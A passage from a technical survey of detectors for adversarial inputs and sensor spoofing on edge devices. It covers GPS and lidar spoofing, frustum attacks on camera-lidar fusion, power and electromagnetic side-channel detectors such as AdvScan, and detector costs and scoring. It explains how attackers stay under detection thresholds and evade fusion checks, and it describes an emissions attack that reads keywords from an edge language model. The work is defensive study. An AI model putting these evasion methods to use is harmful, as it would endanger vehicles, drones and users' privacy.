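| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Largest undetected drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 37 seconds | 18 m per second |
| 2.4 m | 26 minutes | 24 m per second |
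| 3.0 m | 2 days | 30 m per second |

Raising the threshold lets the attacker move the position faster, except in the cumulative test, where the long-term speed depends only on b. Raising that test's threshold, τ, makes false alarms rarer and adds only a fixed few metres to the total error, however long the attack lasts.

Urbina and colleagues found that a cumulative test protected a water tank with fewer false alarms than a single-reading test. The tank's inlet closes when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so to cause a spill, an attacker has to make the sensor read 0.3 metres too low. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. With the single-reading test, the attacker could spill water unless the threshold was low enough to cause frequent false alarms. With the cumulative test, a threshold that gave one false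 alarm every 170 minutes prevented a spill. That rate is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation. Most of the earlier detectors that the researchers reviewed used single-reading tests.

A detector can also predict one sensor's readings partly from another's. From more than 200 GB of recorded network traffic at a large American water utility, the researchers chose two signals that nearly always moved together. A model trained on both detected smaller deviations than a model trained on one, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the signals. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can make all the readings match the detector's predictions while driving the plant into any state.

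### Checking GPS against motion sensors

Motion sensors are accurate over seconds but drift over minutes, while GPS readings are noisy but their errors don't build up. A detector that compares the two catches a sudden jump to a false position, because the motion sensors recorded no matching movement. Designers have also considered this check hard to evade, since an attacker outside the vehicle can transmit false GPS signals but can't read the sensors inside.

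Jung and Yoon showed that this secrecy is weaker than it seems. Anything attached to a vehicle experiences nearly the same motion as the sensors inside it. Their attacker attaches a device with its own motion sensor to the vehicle and uses it to estimate, well enough, the position that the navigation software expects. In tests with PX4, the false positions stayed within the range that the software accepted. They also examined the sum of the residuals over time, which might reveal a slow attack, and false speeds, since GPS receivers report speed as well as position.

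The attack requires prior access to the vehicle, which rules out many attackers. But an attacker may not need such precise knowledge if the software handles the sensors badly. In the conference talk *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim (2026) presented an architectural weakness in drones' sensor fusion that lets an attacker hijack a drone and control its path precisely.

A third sensor helps only if it measures the quantity the attacker is changing. The simulated drone in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* has lidar, satellite positioning, motion sensors and a barometer, and the attacker manipulates the lidar and satellite positioning together. The barometer gives only height, and the motion sensors give only speed, with noise of 0.08 metres per second. If the two false positions agree, there is no other direct measurement of horizontal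 position to check them against. A false drift of 0.08 metres per second, no larger than the usual noise in the speed readings, would move the drone 4.8 metres off course in a minute.

### Checking a camera against lidar

A camera and a lidar respond to different properties of an object. A printed patch may stop an object-detection model from recognising a pedestrian in the camera image, but the pedestrian's body still reflects the lidar's pulses. If an attacker creates false lidar returns on an empty road, the camera image has no matching object.

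To compare camera and lidar detections, the device must first decide which ones are of the same object. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) gives a common rule. The software projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image, then divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result is above a threshold, it treats the boxes as the same object.

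The device also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to deceive both to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a false obstacle. If it brakes only when both report one, an attacker can hide a pedestrian by deceiving just one sensor. A separate alarm for disagreement avoids this choice, but harmless mismatches can also trigger it.

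The matching rule can be exploited because a camera measures direction much better than distance. A box in the image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region, called a frustum, that widens with distance from the lens. False lidar points anywhere in that region appear inside the same box. Khan and colleagues describe how Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this with "frustum attacks", in which the attacker manipulates only the lidar and makes the false points consistent with a real object in the camera image.

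A simplified example shows how large an error the rule can miss. Suppose a car is 30 metres away, the matching threshold is 0.5, and the attacker makes the lidar report a car of the same size in the same direction but at another distance. The width and height of its projected box are inversely proportional to distance, so the overlap is the square of the ratio of the smaller distance to the larger. The rule therefore accepts any false distance between about 21 and 42 metres. An error of nine metres could be enough to make a vehicle brake hard for no reason. Checking that the car's distance changes smoothly over time would help, but an attacker could then move the false points gradually, as in the GPS example.

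### One object that deceives several sensors

Other attacks deceive several sensors at once. A single physical object can do this because its colour and texture affect the camera, its shape affects both the camera and the lidar, and its material affects how strongly it reflects radar. The attacker looks for a combination of these properties that makes every model fail together. If the attack succeeds, the sensors agree, so a detector that checks for disagreement does not flag it.

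Khan and colleagues list two studies that used physical objects to hide from cameras and lidar together. A third, by Zhu and colleagues, used objects that interfered with cameras, lidar and radar at once and bypassed the checks between them. Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack in which infrared laser light deceives the camera while false returns deceive the lidar, producing false objects that the fusion software accepted with high confidence. They ran this attack only digitally, so they didn't test whether someone could aim and time both signals at a moving vehicle. A single physical object needs no such coordination, because every sensor detects it in the same place.

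Researchers have studied attacks on sensor fusion far less than attacks on a single sensor. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only six attacked the fusion step. Sixteen recommended combining sensors as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they had demonstrated.

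## Detectors that measure the chip's power use and emissions

Detectors that compare sensors or examine activations cannot be used on a device with only one camera and a licensed model whose internals are sealed, but the device's owner can still measure the chip's power use. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) used such measurements to check whether someone had altered a licensed model. Their later method, AdvScan, uses them to look for adversarial inputs.

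### Why arithmetic shows up in the power supply

A chip draws a small burst of current when the bits it stores change. If a stored number goes from 0 to 1, one bit changes, and if it goes from 0 to 255, eight do. A neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so different inputs change different bits. The current therefore varies with the data, even when the chip runs the same instructions.

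The parts of a chip share their supply wiring, so a burst of current in one part slightly lowers the voltage everywhere. Yan, Qiu and Zhang, in *UniGuard*, write the drop as

V = I · R + L · dI/dt

where I is the current, and R and L are the resistance and inductance of the wiring. The first term depends on how much current flows and the second on how quickly it changes. Changing currents also produce an electromagnetic field, which a probe near the chip can pick up.

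An eavesdropper can also exploit the signals that these detectors rely on. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recorded the emissions of an edge device while it computed the last layer of a language model. The paper used 120,750 recordings to train attack models to recognise which of 50 sensitive keywords, such as "cancer" or "depression", the language model was producing.

### AdvScan step by step

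Paul and Zuzak put a 10-ohm resistor in the chip's supply line and record the voltage across it, which rises by 10 millivolts for each extra milliamp of current. They record only while the chip runs the model's final layer, where adversarial inputs differed most from normal ones, but they based this choice on a single adversarial image for each of two models.

Before deployment, the owner runs about 100 known normal inputs for each class and records one trace per input. A band-pass filter then keeps only a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the chip's activity is strongest. Without the filter, the researchers had to average 150 traces to see the difference between normal and adversarial inputs through the noise. The detector must work from a single trace because an attacker may submit an input only once.

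The software picks one filtered trace per class at random as the template. It then calculates the Pearson correlation between the template a and every other trace b from that class:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

The correlation is 1 if the traces have exactly the same shape and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations show how much normal traces of that class vary.

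When a new input arrives, the software correlates its trace with the template of the class that the model predicted. If an attack makes the model read a handwritten 0 as a 6, the trace has to resemble that of a normal 6. A t-test measures how far the new correlation r is from the average m of the stored ones:

t = (r − m) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the stored correlations. The test converts t into a p-value, the probability that a normal input would give a result at least this extreme, and the detector flags any input with a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

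The detector's threshold depends heavily on what n means. If n is the 100 stored correlations, the detector flags any input whose correlation is more than about 0.47 standard deviations from the average, which would include about 64% of normal inputs. If n is 1, because there is only one new trace, the threshold is about 4.7 standard deviations. Paul and Zuzak don't say which value their software uses, but only n = 1 fits their results. They checked that 100 correlations per class roughly followed a normal distribution, but that is too few to measure how often normal inputs fall 4.7 or more standard deviations from the average, so the true false positive rate could be well above 1 in 100,000.

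### Forty errors in 318,400 tests

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers and three small models. They generated the adversarial inputs with the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Protected model | Tests per chip | Errors, Cortex-M4 chip | Errors, Cortex-M33 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46,000 | 4 | 2 |
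| Tiny colour photographs | 46,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Spoken keywords | 67,200 | 15 | 9 |

All 40 errors were adversarial inputs that the detector missed. It raised no false alarms, but the test probably included few normal inputs. The totals exactly match a design with 100 adversarial examples for each pair of true and false labels in each of the five attacks, plus 100 normal inputs per class. If that was the design, only 6,400 of the 318,400 inputs were normal, and a detector that flagged everything would have been right 98% of the time. A camera takes 6,400 frames in under four minutes, so the absence of false alarms in this test is weak evidence that they would be rare in long-term use.

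Paul and Zuzak also tried to show why the method works. They took images of 0 that an attack had caused the model to classify as 6, and found that both the activations and the power traces were unusual. However, they measured how far the activations were from those of a normal 0, and the activations of a normal 6 would also be far from those. The power result is better evidence because they compared the adversarial traces with the template for 6.

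### The filter and the on-chip converter

AdvScan can run on the same microcontroller as the model or on a second chip. In the two-chip version, an external converter samples the voltage 105 million times a second, fast enough to record a 26.25 MHz signal. The microcontrollers' own converters take only 5.14 and 5.33 million samples a second, too few to correctly represent frequencies above about 2.6 MHz.

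These converters could still record the 26.25 MHz signal, but it would appear at a lower frequency, about 0.55 or 0.40 MHz. A designer could move the filter there if the converter's input circuit lets the original signal through. Paul and Zuzak describe only the 26.25 MHz filter, which they say they applied to all traces. They don't explain how it works with the slower converters, or which converter produced the accuracy figures. The high accuracy and the short on-chip delay may therefore come from different set-ups.

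Both versions store 5,000 samples, which span 0.048 milliseconds with the external converter and almost a millisecond with the internal ones. The whole model reportedly runs in 0.96 milliseconds, so a trace from the internal converters would cover far more than the final layer.

### Holding back the output or checking it in parallel

The device can hold back each answer until the detector has accepted the trace. This prevents the device from acting on a flagged input but delays every normal answer. Alternatively, a second chip can check the trace while the device acts on the answer immediately. This adds no delay, but an attack may take effect before the detector flags it.

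| Where the check runs | Link to the second chip | Time until the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip | None | 2.6 ms |
| Second chip | SPI, 8 Mbit/s | 12.6 ms |
| Second chip | I²C, 400 kbit/s | 228 ms |
| Second chip | UART, 115.2 kbit/s | 871 ms |

These times include the 0.96 milliseconds for the model itself. Paul and Zuzak calculated the transfer times from the trace size and link speed rather than measuring them. They don't say which model takes 0.96 milliseconds, but it can't be ResNet-20, the photograph classifier, which needs about 40 million multiplications per image. The Cortex-M4 chip runs at up to 72 MHz, so even at two multiplications per clock cycle, it would need over a quarter of a second per image. AdvScan's processing adds about 1.65 milliseconds, which would hardly slow ResNet-20 down.

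Over UART, the slowest link, a 10-kilobyte trace takes 868 milliseconds to transfer, so a voice-controlled lock could be open for most of a second before the alarm. A slow link also limits how many inputs the detector can check. At 30 inputs a second, the second chip would receive only about one trace in 26 over UART. SPI, the fastest of the three links, can carry at most 100 traces a second.

### A test with an informed attacker

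Paul and Zuzak also considered an attacker who knows how AdvScan works and can see its p-values and threshold. The attacker starts with a large change to an image and shrinks it until the detector no longer flags the image. In 500 runs for each attack, none of the final images still fooled the model, because by the time the power trace looked normal, the change was too small to alter the model's answer.

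This is useful evidence, but only about attackers who lower the strength of a standard attack. The attacker's search never used the p-values to choose which pixels to change, so it could not optimise an input both to fool the model and to look normal to the detector. The search also lowered the strength in coarse steps, from 0.5 to 0.1, then to 0.05 and 0.01, so it could have missed a narrow range in which an input does both. Paul and Zuzak don't report how many different images the 500 runs used.

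Yan and colleagues tested their own power detector, UniGuard, against something closer to a real adaptive attack. UniGuard protects models that run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. A sensor on the same chip measures how far a signal travels through a chain of logic gates in a fixed time. When the voltage drops, the gates slow down and the signal doesn't get as far. A neural network trained on readings from normal and attack inputs then classifies new readings, with an overall accuracy of 94.0% on models that recognize handwritten digits.

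Yan and colleagues tested an attacker who started with an input that already fooled the model and searched for a further change that would make the detector accept it. The attacker could see the detector's output but not its parameters, and estimated the gradient from up to 65,536 queries. The success rate was close to zero. But the further change could be at most 1/255 of the brightness range, which left little room to find one that worked. Yan and colleagues also attribute the low success rate to noise in the power readings, which made the gradient hard to estimate. An attacker who trained a surrogate of the detector might avoid that noise.

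### Detecting attacks from electromagnetic emissions

*EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) uses a probe near an FPGA to record the chip's emissions while it classifies images, so the detector needs no electrical connection to the device. Software splits each recording into segments that correspond to parts of the computation, then measures the strength of each frequency over time. For every segment, a neural network predicts the image's class from these frequencies alone.

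On pictures of clothes in ten classes, the networks for most segments guessed correctly only 23% to 70% of the time. The guesses don't have to be right, because the detector uses only their usual pattern. For each class, an autoencoder learns which combinations of scores normal inputs produce. The detector flags an input when the autoencoder for the predicted class reconstructs the input's scores poorly. As with AdvScan, training requires no adversarial examples.

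At a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught an average of 91% of the projected gradient descent examples and 94% of the Carlini-Wagner examples. It caught nearly all examples for most target classes, but only 66% to 75% when the attacker's target was "T-shirt" or "shirt". The chip produces similar emissions when it classifies similar clothes, so an attacker who doesn't need a particular wrong answer could choose one that resembles the right one. A 10% false positive rate would also mean about three false alarms a second on video at 30 frames per second.

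The method needs much faster recording equipment than AdvScan. The FPGA ran at 150 MHz, and Ding and colleagues needed about 2 billion samples a second for good results. At 1 billion, the accuracy of the network for the first segment fell from 65% to 32%. The detector produced its result 169 milliseconds after the model had finished, though running the networks for different segments in parallel would shorten the delay. Ding and colleagues call an adaptive attack "extremely hard" because emissions depend on the input in a complicated way, but they did not test one.

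### Combining physical signals with activations

*SentinelAI*, a preprint by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (not the lidar researchers with the same surnames), combines physical measurements with activations. One part of the detector summarises each layer's activations by their average, spread, shape and share of zeros. Another part compares power use, emissions and running time with a profile of the predicted class. A small network weights each part. On eight kinds of edge device, the combined detector caught 97.4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.6%. It caught 84.6% at 3.2% using activations alone, and 78.1% at 4.1% using physical signals alone.

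These figures need independent confirmation. The detector reads the power use only 1,000 times a second, or about 12 times during the model's 12.4-millisecond run, which is too few to follow the computation in any detail. The preprint reports that detection fell only to 93.5% after ten rounds of adaptive attack, but it gives this result in a figure caption without describing the attack. The acknowledgements still contain a placeholder for the funders' names. The preprint also claims to be the first to use physical signals to detect adversarial inputs, although *EMShepherd* appeared in 2023. Even if the results are confirmed, the full detector needs the model's activations, so it can't protect a sealed model.

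*Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, by Bouhlal and Brust, adds to the doubts about slow power readings. They trained a classifier on a Jetson AGX Orin's built-in readings of power, temperature, memory and processor load, taken every 10 milliseconds. The classifier did no better than chance. They suggest that the operating system's background activity hid any small effect of the adversarial images.

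| Detector | Samples per second | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMShepherd, clothing images | About 2 billion needed | 91% to 94% | 10% |
| AdvScan | 105 million or about 5 million | 99.99% | None observed |
| SentinelAI, physical signals only | 1,000 for power, 10,000 for emissions | 78.1% | 4.1% |
| Jetson's built-in readings, projected gradient descent | 100 | 47% | 48% |

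The table can't be used to rank the detectors because the devices, models and attacks differ. Still, the results suggest that a designer shouldn't expect a board's ordinary power monitor to match AdvScan. Results also vary among detectors that use a processor's event counters. Bouhlal and Brust report that Alam and Maniatakos achieved up to 99.25% accuracy by counting how often the processor had to fetch data from slower memory, while Derasari and colleagues found no reliable pattern in such counters.

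### Temperature, ageing and recalibration

A chip's power use also changes with its temperature and age. Suppose the correlations for normal inputs in one class average 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With a cutoff 4.7 standard deviations below the average, AdvScan flags correlations below about 0.853. If warm weather lowers the average to 0.85, it will flag more than half of normal inputs. To prevent this, the owner could record equal numbers of normal traces in cool and warm conditions, but the combined standard deviation would be about 0.027 and the cutoff would fall to about 0.75. AdvScan would then accept an adversarial input with a correlation of 0.80, which it would have caught before.

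Paul and Zuzak recommend re-recording the normal traces periodically to correct for such changes. They report no tests at different temperatures or on aged chips, so it is unclear how often this would be necessary. Each recalibration also needs inputs that the owner knows to be normal, which may be hard to arrange for a sensor already in the field.

Temperature can also distort an experiment. When Bouhlal and Brust processed all the images of one type before starting the next, the board warmed up and its memory filled, which changed the readings. A classifier could have learned to recognise a warm board instead of an attack. They solved this by alternating normal and adversarial images. Paul and Zuzak don't report the order in which they recorded their traces, so temperature might have contributed to AdvScan's results.

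A new model or a different type of chip needs new templates. Paul and Zuzak recorded separate templates for their two microcontrollers, but did not test whether a template also works on another chip of the same type. Small physical differences may matter, since UniGuard's accuracy fell to between 41% and 48% when Yan and colleagues moved its sensor to other places on the same FPGA. Adding some traces from the new positions to the training data raised accuracy to between 70% and 91%. If copies of a chip differ as much as these positions do, a manufacturer would have to calibrate every device separately.

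A failing component or an altered model can also change the power trace, so an alarm doesn't identify its cause. Reducing the chip's emissions to stop eavesdroppers also conflicts with detection. Sato and colleagues recommend shielding and circuits that draw constant power where an attacker might get close to the device, but a circuit whose power use doesn't depend on the data would remove the signal that a power detector needs.

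## What detection costs in memory, time and energy

A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. In that time the device has to read the sensor, preprocess the image, run the protected model, run the detector and act on the result. If the model takes 20 milliseconds and the sensor reading, preprocessing and response together take 5, 8 milliseconds remain for the detector. A thermometer that takes one reading a second leaves far more time.

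Microcontrollers have two kinds of memory. Flash keeps its contents without power and usually holds the program and the model's weights. RAM holds the input and the activations while the model runs. A detector's published size often covers only its weights. Benmachiche and colleagues give 100 KB as the usual limit, which would hold 25,000 weights at 4 bytes each, or 100,000 at 1 byte, with no room for anything else.

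Energy is voltage × current × time, so halving the running time at the same current halves the energy.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

A device can save time and energy by running a cheap test on every input and an expensive one only on those that the cheap test flags. The average cost per input is

C = c₁ + p · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two tests and p is the share of inputs that the cheap test flags. Suppose the cheap test takes 2 milliseconds and flags 5% of normal inputs, and the expensive one takes 60 milliseconds. Without an attack, the average is 2 + 0.05 × 60 = 5 milliseconds. A flagged frame still takes 62 milliseconds, nearly twice the time available. The average is therefore a good guide to battery life but not to whether the device meets its deadline.

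The second test can remove false alarms, but it can't catch an attack that the first one missed. If the first test catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the device catches only 85.5%.

An attacker can also make the device do more work by sending inputs that always trigger the fast first test. In the example, the average time per input would rise from 5 to 62 milliseconds. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 attacks that waste a model's time or energy. Several target early-exit networks, which stop computing once their confidence is high enough, and keep them from stopping early. None of the 25 targets a detector of adversarial inputs, but a two-stage detector has the same weakness in principle. Limiting the number of slow checks per second would protect the battery, but an attacker could use up the limit and then send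 the real attack.

### Screening images before sending them to the cloud

Some devices only collect images and send them to a model in the cloud. *RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for these devices. It works without the protected model, so the device can discard a flagged image instead of sending it.

The detector is a network of three convolutional layers with about 12 KB of weights. After each layer, it averages the absolute size of the layer's outputs. The researchers call this average "energy", but it is unrelated to electrical energy. They trained the layers one at a time on normal images and adversarial images made with projected gradient descent. Training pushed the average towards 0.1 for normal images, and towards 0.9, 1.3 and 2 in the three layers for adversarial ones.

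The first two layers each have two thresholds, set from 1,000 normal images. The device accepts an image if its average is below the 62nd percentile for those images and flags it if the average is above the 97th. Anything in between goes on to the next layer. The last layer has a single threshold at the 92nd percentile. About 65% of normal images should therefore need only the first layer. These early exits cut the energy used for detection by 66%.

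The thresholds also cause frequent false alarms, because the first layer alone flags about 3% of normal images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the classifier labelled 62% of normal images correctly without the detector. With the detector, 59% passed and were labelled correctly, so it rejected about 5% of the images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. At 30 images a second, that rate would mean three false alarms every two seconds.

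A random adversarial image from CIFAR-100 had a 96% to 98% chance of scoring higher than a random normal one when the attack was the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent or one of their variants. The chance fell to about 80% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. It was 97% to 98% for images with plain random noise, so the detector may be responding to noise in general, in which case a camera in dim light could set it off. Moitra and colleagues call some of their tests white-box, but they mean that the attacker knew the network used to make the training attacks. No attack tried to keep the detector's averages low.

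### Whether screening saves energy

Moitra and colleagues also ran the detector on a Raspberry Pi 4. Their measurements of current and time, with the 12-volt supply they report, give these figures for one CIFAR-100 image:

| Step | Current | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, first layer only | 120 mA | 0.3 ms | 0.43 mJ |
| Detection, all three layers | 120 mA | 1.3 ms | 1.9 mJ |
| Sending the image over Wi-Fi | 160 mA | 3.5 ms | 6.7 mJ |

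A Raspberry Pi 4 normally runs on 5 volts, but a different voltage would change all three energies by the same factor. Even if every image left after the first layer, the device would have to discard more than 6% of its images before detection saved energy. That threshold rises to 28% if every image goes through all three layers, so detection uses extra energy when attacks are rare.

The paper's savings come from tests in which half of the images were adversarial. Most of the savings were on a simulated custom chip, where detection used 1/25 of the energy of one earlier detector and 1/64 of the energy of another. According to the abstract, the whole system became more than 166 times as energy-efficient. That figure can't refer to total energy, because the device still had to send the normal half of the images.

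The custom chip does better than the Raspberry Pi mainly because it fetches less data from external memory. In the simulation, reading one 16-bit number from external memory takes 184 picojoules, as much energy as 200 multiplications.

The running times are short partly because the images are small. CIFAR-100 images are 32 × 32 pixels, and a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels. If time grew in proportion, all three layers would take about 64 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi. The second layer's outputs would grow from 33 KB to 1.6 MB, unless the network shrank the image along the way. Based on these estimates, a detector with only 12 KB of weights may still not fit on a microcontroller.

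### Reusing work that the detector has already done

Feature squeezing is slow because it runs the protected model again on each simplified copy of the image. *GERALT*, a 2023 conference paper by Chen and Ray, reduces this repetition by using smaller networks to process the simplified copies. The protected model then continues from one of their intermediate results instead of starting again from the image.

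In the main experiment, the classifier AlexNet took over from a middle layer of SqueezeNet, a network about a fiftieth of its size. The two networks' layers don't fit together directly. Accuracy on traffic signs fell from 93.6% to 76.6% at best when the researchers only resized the data, but rose to 94.7% when they changed SqueezeNet's structure to match.

Chen and Ray built the design on an FPGA, with buffers for the shared results so that detection and classification can overlap. It ran more than three times as fast as Eyeriss, a standard design for neural-network chips. They report relative speeds rather than milliseconds, so it's unclear whether the design would meet the 33-millisecond limit. Their development board also had 9.5 MB of on-chip memory, far more than a microcontroller has.

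The detector caught 94.8% of the adversarial signs, slightly more than ordinary feature squeezing did. The only attack tested was DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the nearest boundary between classes. Squeezing easily removes such small changes, so this was an easy test.

Some newer detectors, including those by Yang and colleagues and Paul and Zuzak, avoid the extra runs altogether.

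### Four families of anomaly detector

Many devices process vibration, temperature or heart signals instead of images, and their detectors can be much smaller. Benmachiche and colleagues divide anomaly detectors for such devices into four families:

| Family | How it decides | Memory | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, such as isolation forests | Counts the cuts needed to isolate a reading | Under 160 KB | Under 50 ms |
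| One-class methods | Draws a boundary around normal data | Often too much for a microcontroller | No general figure |
| Small neural networks | Predicts or reconstructs the readings | More than trees | Under 50 ms for one video model on a mobile device |
| Statistical thresholds | Compares readings with an average or a limit | Under 10 KB | Close to zero |

The figures come from separate studies on different devices, so they can be compared only roughly. Most of the studies measured accuracy on stored data without also measuring memory, time and power. The limit for trees is above the survey's own budget of 100 KB, and 50 milliseconds is too slow for 30 decisions a second.

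A tree-based detector takes less memory with fewer trees. Isolation forests commonly use 100 trees, each built from 256 readings. Such a tree has up to 511 nodes, so at 8 bytes per node the forest needs up to 409 KB. Twenty-four trees would fit in 100 KB, but the scores would vary more from one randomly built forest to the next.

One-class methods often have to store examples from the edge of the normal data. Five hundred examples with 50 values each take 100 KB at 4 bytes per value. Comparing a new reading with all of them takes only about 25,000 multiplications, so memory limits these methods well before computing time does.

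Trees usually classify each reading separately and can miss a fault that shows only in the order of the readings. Neural networks that process sequences, like the one Birhan trained on thermometer data, can catch such faults but need more memory. Statistical thresholds are the only method that fits easily on every microcontroller, though simple thresholds miss complex patterns.

### Storing numbers in fewer bits

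Designers usually shrink a model by quantising it, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits. An 8-bit version stores each weight w as a whole number q, one of 256 possible values:

w ≈ s · (q − z)

The scale s sets the size of each step, and z is the whole number that stands for zero. The 8-bit weights take a quarter of the memory of 32-bit weights. Many devices also quantise the activations, so an attacker's small change to the input may vanish in the rounding, or it may push a value to the next step and become larger.

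In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested ten attacks and six defences on three small image models for microcontrollers. Quantising to 8 bits lowered the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The table shows the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under some of the attacks.

| Attack | 32-bit model | 8-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Square, run on each model | 6.1% | 82.3% |
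| Square, prepared on the 32-bit model | 6.1% | 29.9% |
| DeepFool, prepared on the 32-bit model | 6.6% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞), prepared on the 32-bit model | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack, prepared on the 32-bit model | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Boundary, run on each model | 7.7% | 6.5% |

The Square attack changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that hurt the model's scores. The attack seems to fail against the 8-bit model, but attacks prepared on the 32-bit version still work much of the time. Quantisation mostly made the search harder, because many small changes no longer affected the output. In a separate measurement, the share of zeros in the estimated gradient rose from 70% to 88%. An attacker can avoid this problem by converting the 8-bit weights back to 32-bit numbers and preparing the attack on that copy.

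Quantisation offers some protection. The Boundary attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, fooled both versions of the model, but it needed a change about seven times as large in L2 distance to fool the 8-bit one. Rounding mostly removed DeepFool's very small changes.

Costa and Pinto found that one defence, feature squeezing, can run on microcontrollers with hardware for signal processing or decimal arithmetic. When they used it to clean CIFAR-10 images, the 8-bit model's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 9.8% to 70.6%. On larger photographs of coffee plants, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.4% even with squeezing. They prepared the attacks without accounting for the squeezing, so these figures don't apply to an adaptive attacker.

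Training the model on adversarial examples still helped after quantisation, but it lowered accuracy on normal images. For the 8-bit model that checks whether a person is in the picture, accuracy on these images fell from 91.0% to 78.5%.

Quantisation can harm a detector more than the model it protects. A classifier stays correct as long as the right label keeps the highest score, but a detector can fail when rounding moves its score across the threshold. In experiments by Moitra and colleagues, 12-bit and 16-bit detectors worked well, but versions with 8 bits or fewer missed more attacks. These smaller versions also used more energy in total because fewer images left the detector early, even though an 8-bit multiplication takes a quarter of the energy of a 16-bit one. A designer should therefore set the threshold and measure the error rates on the quantised detector that will run on the device.

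Some models use even fewer bits. *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with about a million weights, most of them limited to three values. This cut the model's size from 4.5 MB to 410 KB. In the best version, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 75.2% to 80.6%. An 8-bit version of the same network reached only 33.8%, less than a 4-bit version, so the results probably depend more on the training than on the number of bits.

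Across six attacks, the model was usually more resistant than a standard benchmark model on spoken commands, but usually less resistant on CIFAR-10. Zakariyya and colleagues argue that their training method automatically limits how strongly the output reacts to small changes. Their proof shows that training calculates the relevant derivatives, which ordinary training also does, but it doesn't show that training keeps them small.

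### What the budget rules out, and what that means for attackers

If the protected model takes m milliseconds and the detector needs k extra runs of it, the total is at least (k + 1) · m milliseconds. Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty measure needs 50 runs, so the model would have to finish each run in under 0.7 milliseconds to process 30 frames a second. Large ensembles also multiply the running time, and they need memory for every member.

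Generative models need too much memory. One of the defences that Costa and Pinto tested uses a generative network to redraw each image, and its more than 2 million weights would take up over 2 MB even at 1 byte each. PatchBlock avoids neural networks, but it still takes 0.32 seconds per image on the Jetson Orin Nano, about ten times the time limit.

The detectors that remain may be easier to imitate. Moitra and colleagues trained theirs in under two hours on one graphics card. They also got a detector trained on one set of images to work on two others by resetting its thresholds with 200 normal images. An attacker without the manufacturer's data could probably train a similar detector as a surrogate, though Moitra and colleagues didn't test whether inputs that pass one detector also pass the other.

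Small detectors are also quick to attack by trial and error. On a Raspberry Pi, a search of 1,080 queries, like the one by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, would spend 1.4 seconds running this detector, compared with nine hours for PAD. Sharing layers between the detector and the classifier might also help the attacker. In Chen and Ray's design, the classifier depends on results from a detection network, so a single change to those results could affect both detection and classification.

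These arguments are inferences, since none of these studies ran the same adaptive attack on both a small and a large detector. A detector's size may also matter less than what it measures. For example, the cumulative test is tiny but still limits how quickly an attacker who knows its settings can build up an error.

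## How detectors are scored

A detector that fits on the device can still be useless if it raises too many false alarms. This problem often doesn't show up in published scores because researchers typically test on a few thousand inputs, often half of them adversarial, while a camera processes millions of frames that are almost all normal.

### The curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives a detector one false positive rate and one true positive rate. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A detector that guesses at random follows the diagonal between them.

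The area under the ROC curve summarizes a detector's performance in one number, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random normal one. Feinman and colleagues' detector had an area of 0.926 on MNIST, which means this chance was 92.6%.

The area under the ROC curve gives every false positive rate equal weight, but a camera can use only the low rates at the far left of the curve. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector that catches no adversarial inputs at those rates can still score 0.99.

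Two detectors with the same area can therefore perform very differently in use. Suppose that with detector A, 2% of normal frames, perhaps those with sun glare, score higher than every adversarial input, and all other normal frames score lower. With detector B, 2% of adversarial inputs score lower than every normal frame, and the rest score higher. Both detectors have an area of 0.98, but at a false positive rate of 1%, A catches no attacks and B catches 98% of them.

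*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives its main results as areas under a curve, which don't show how many attacks the detector would catch at a false-alarm rate that a device could tolerate. *Learning to Verify* (2026) instead sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of normal images, then reports how many attacks it catches.

### Attack success at a fixed false positive rate

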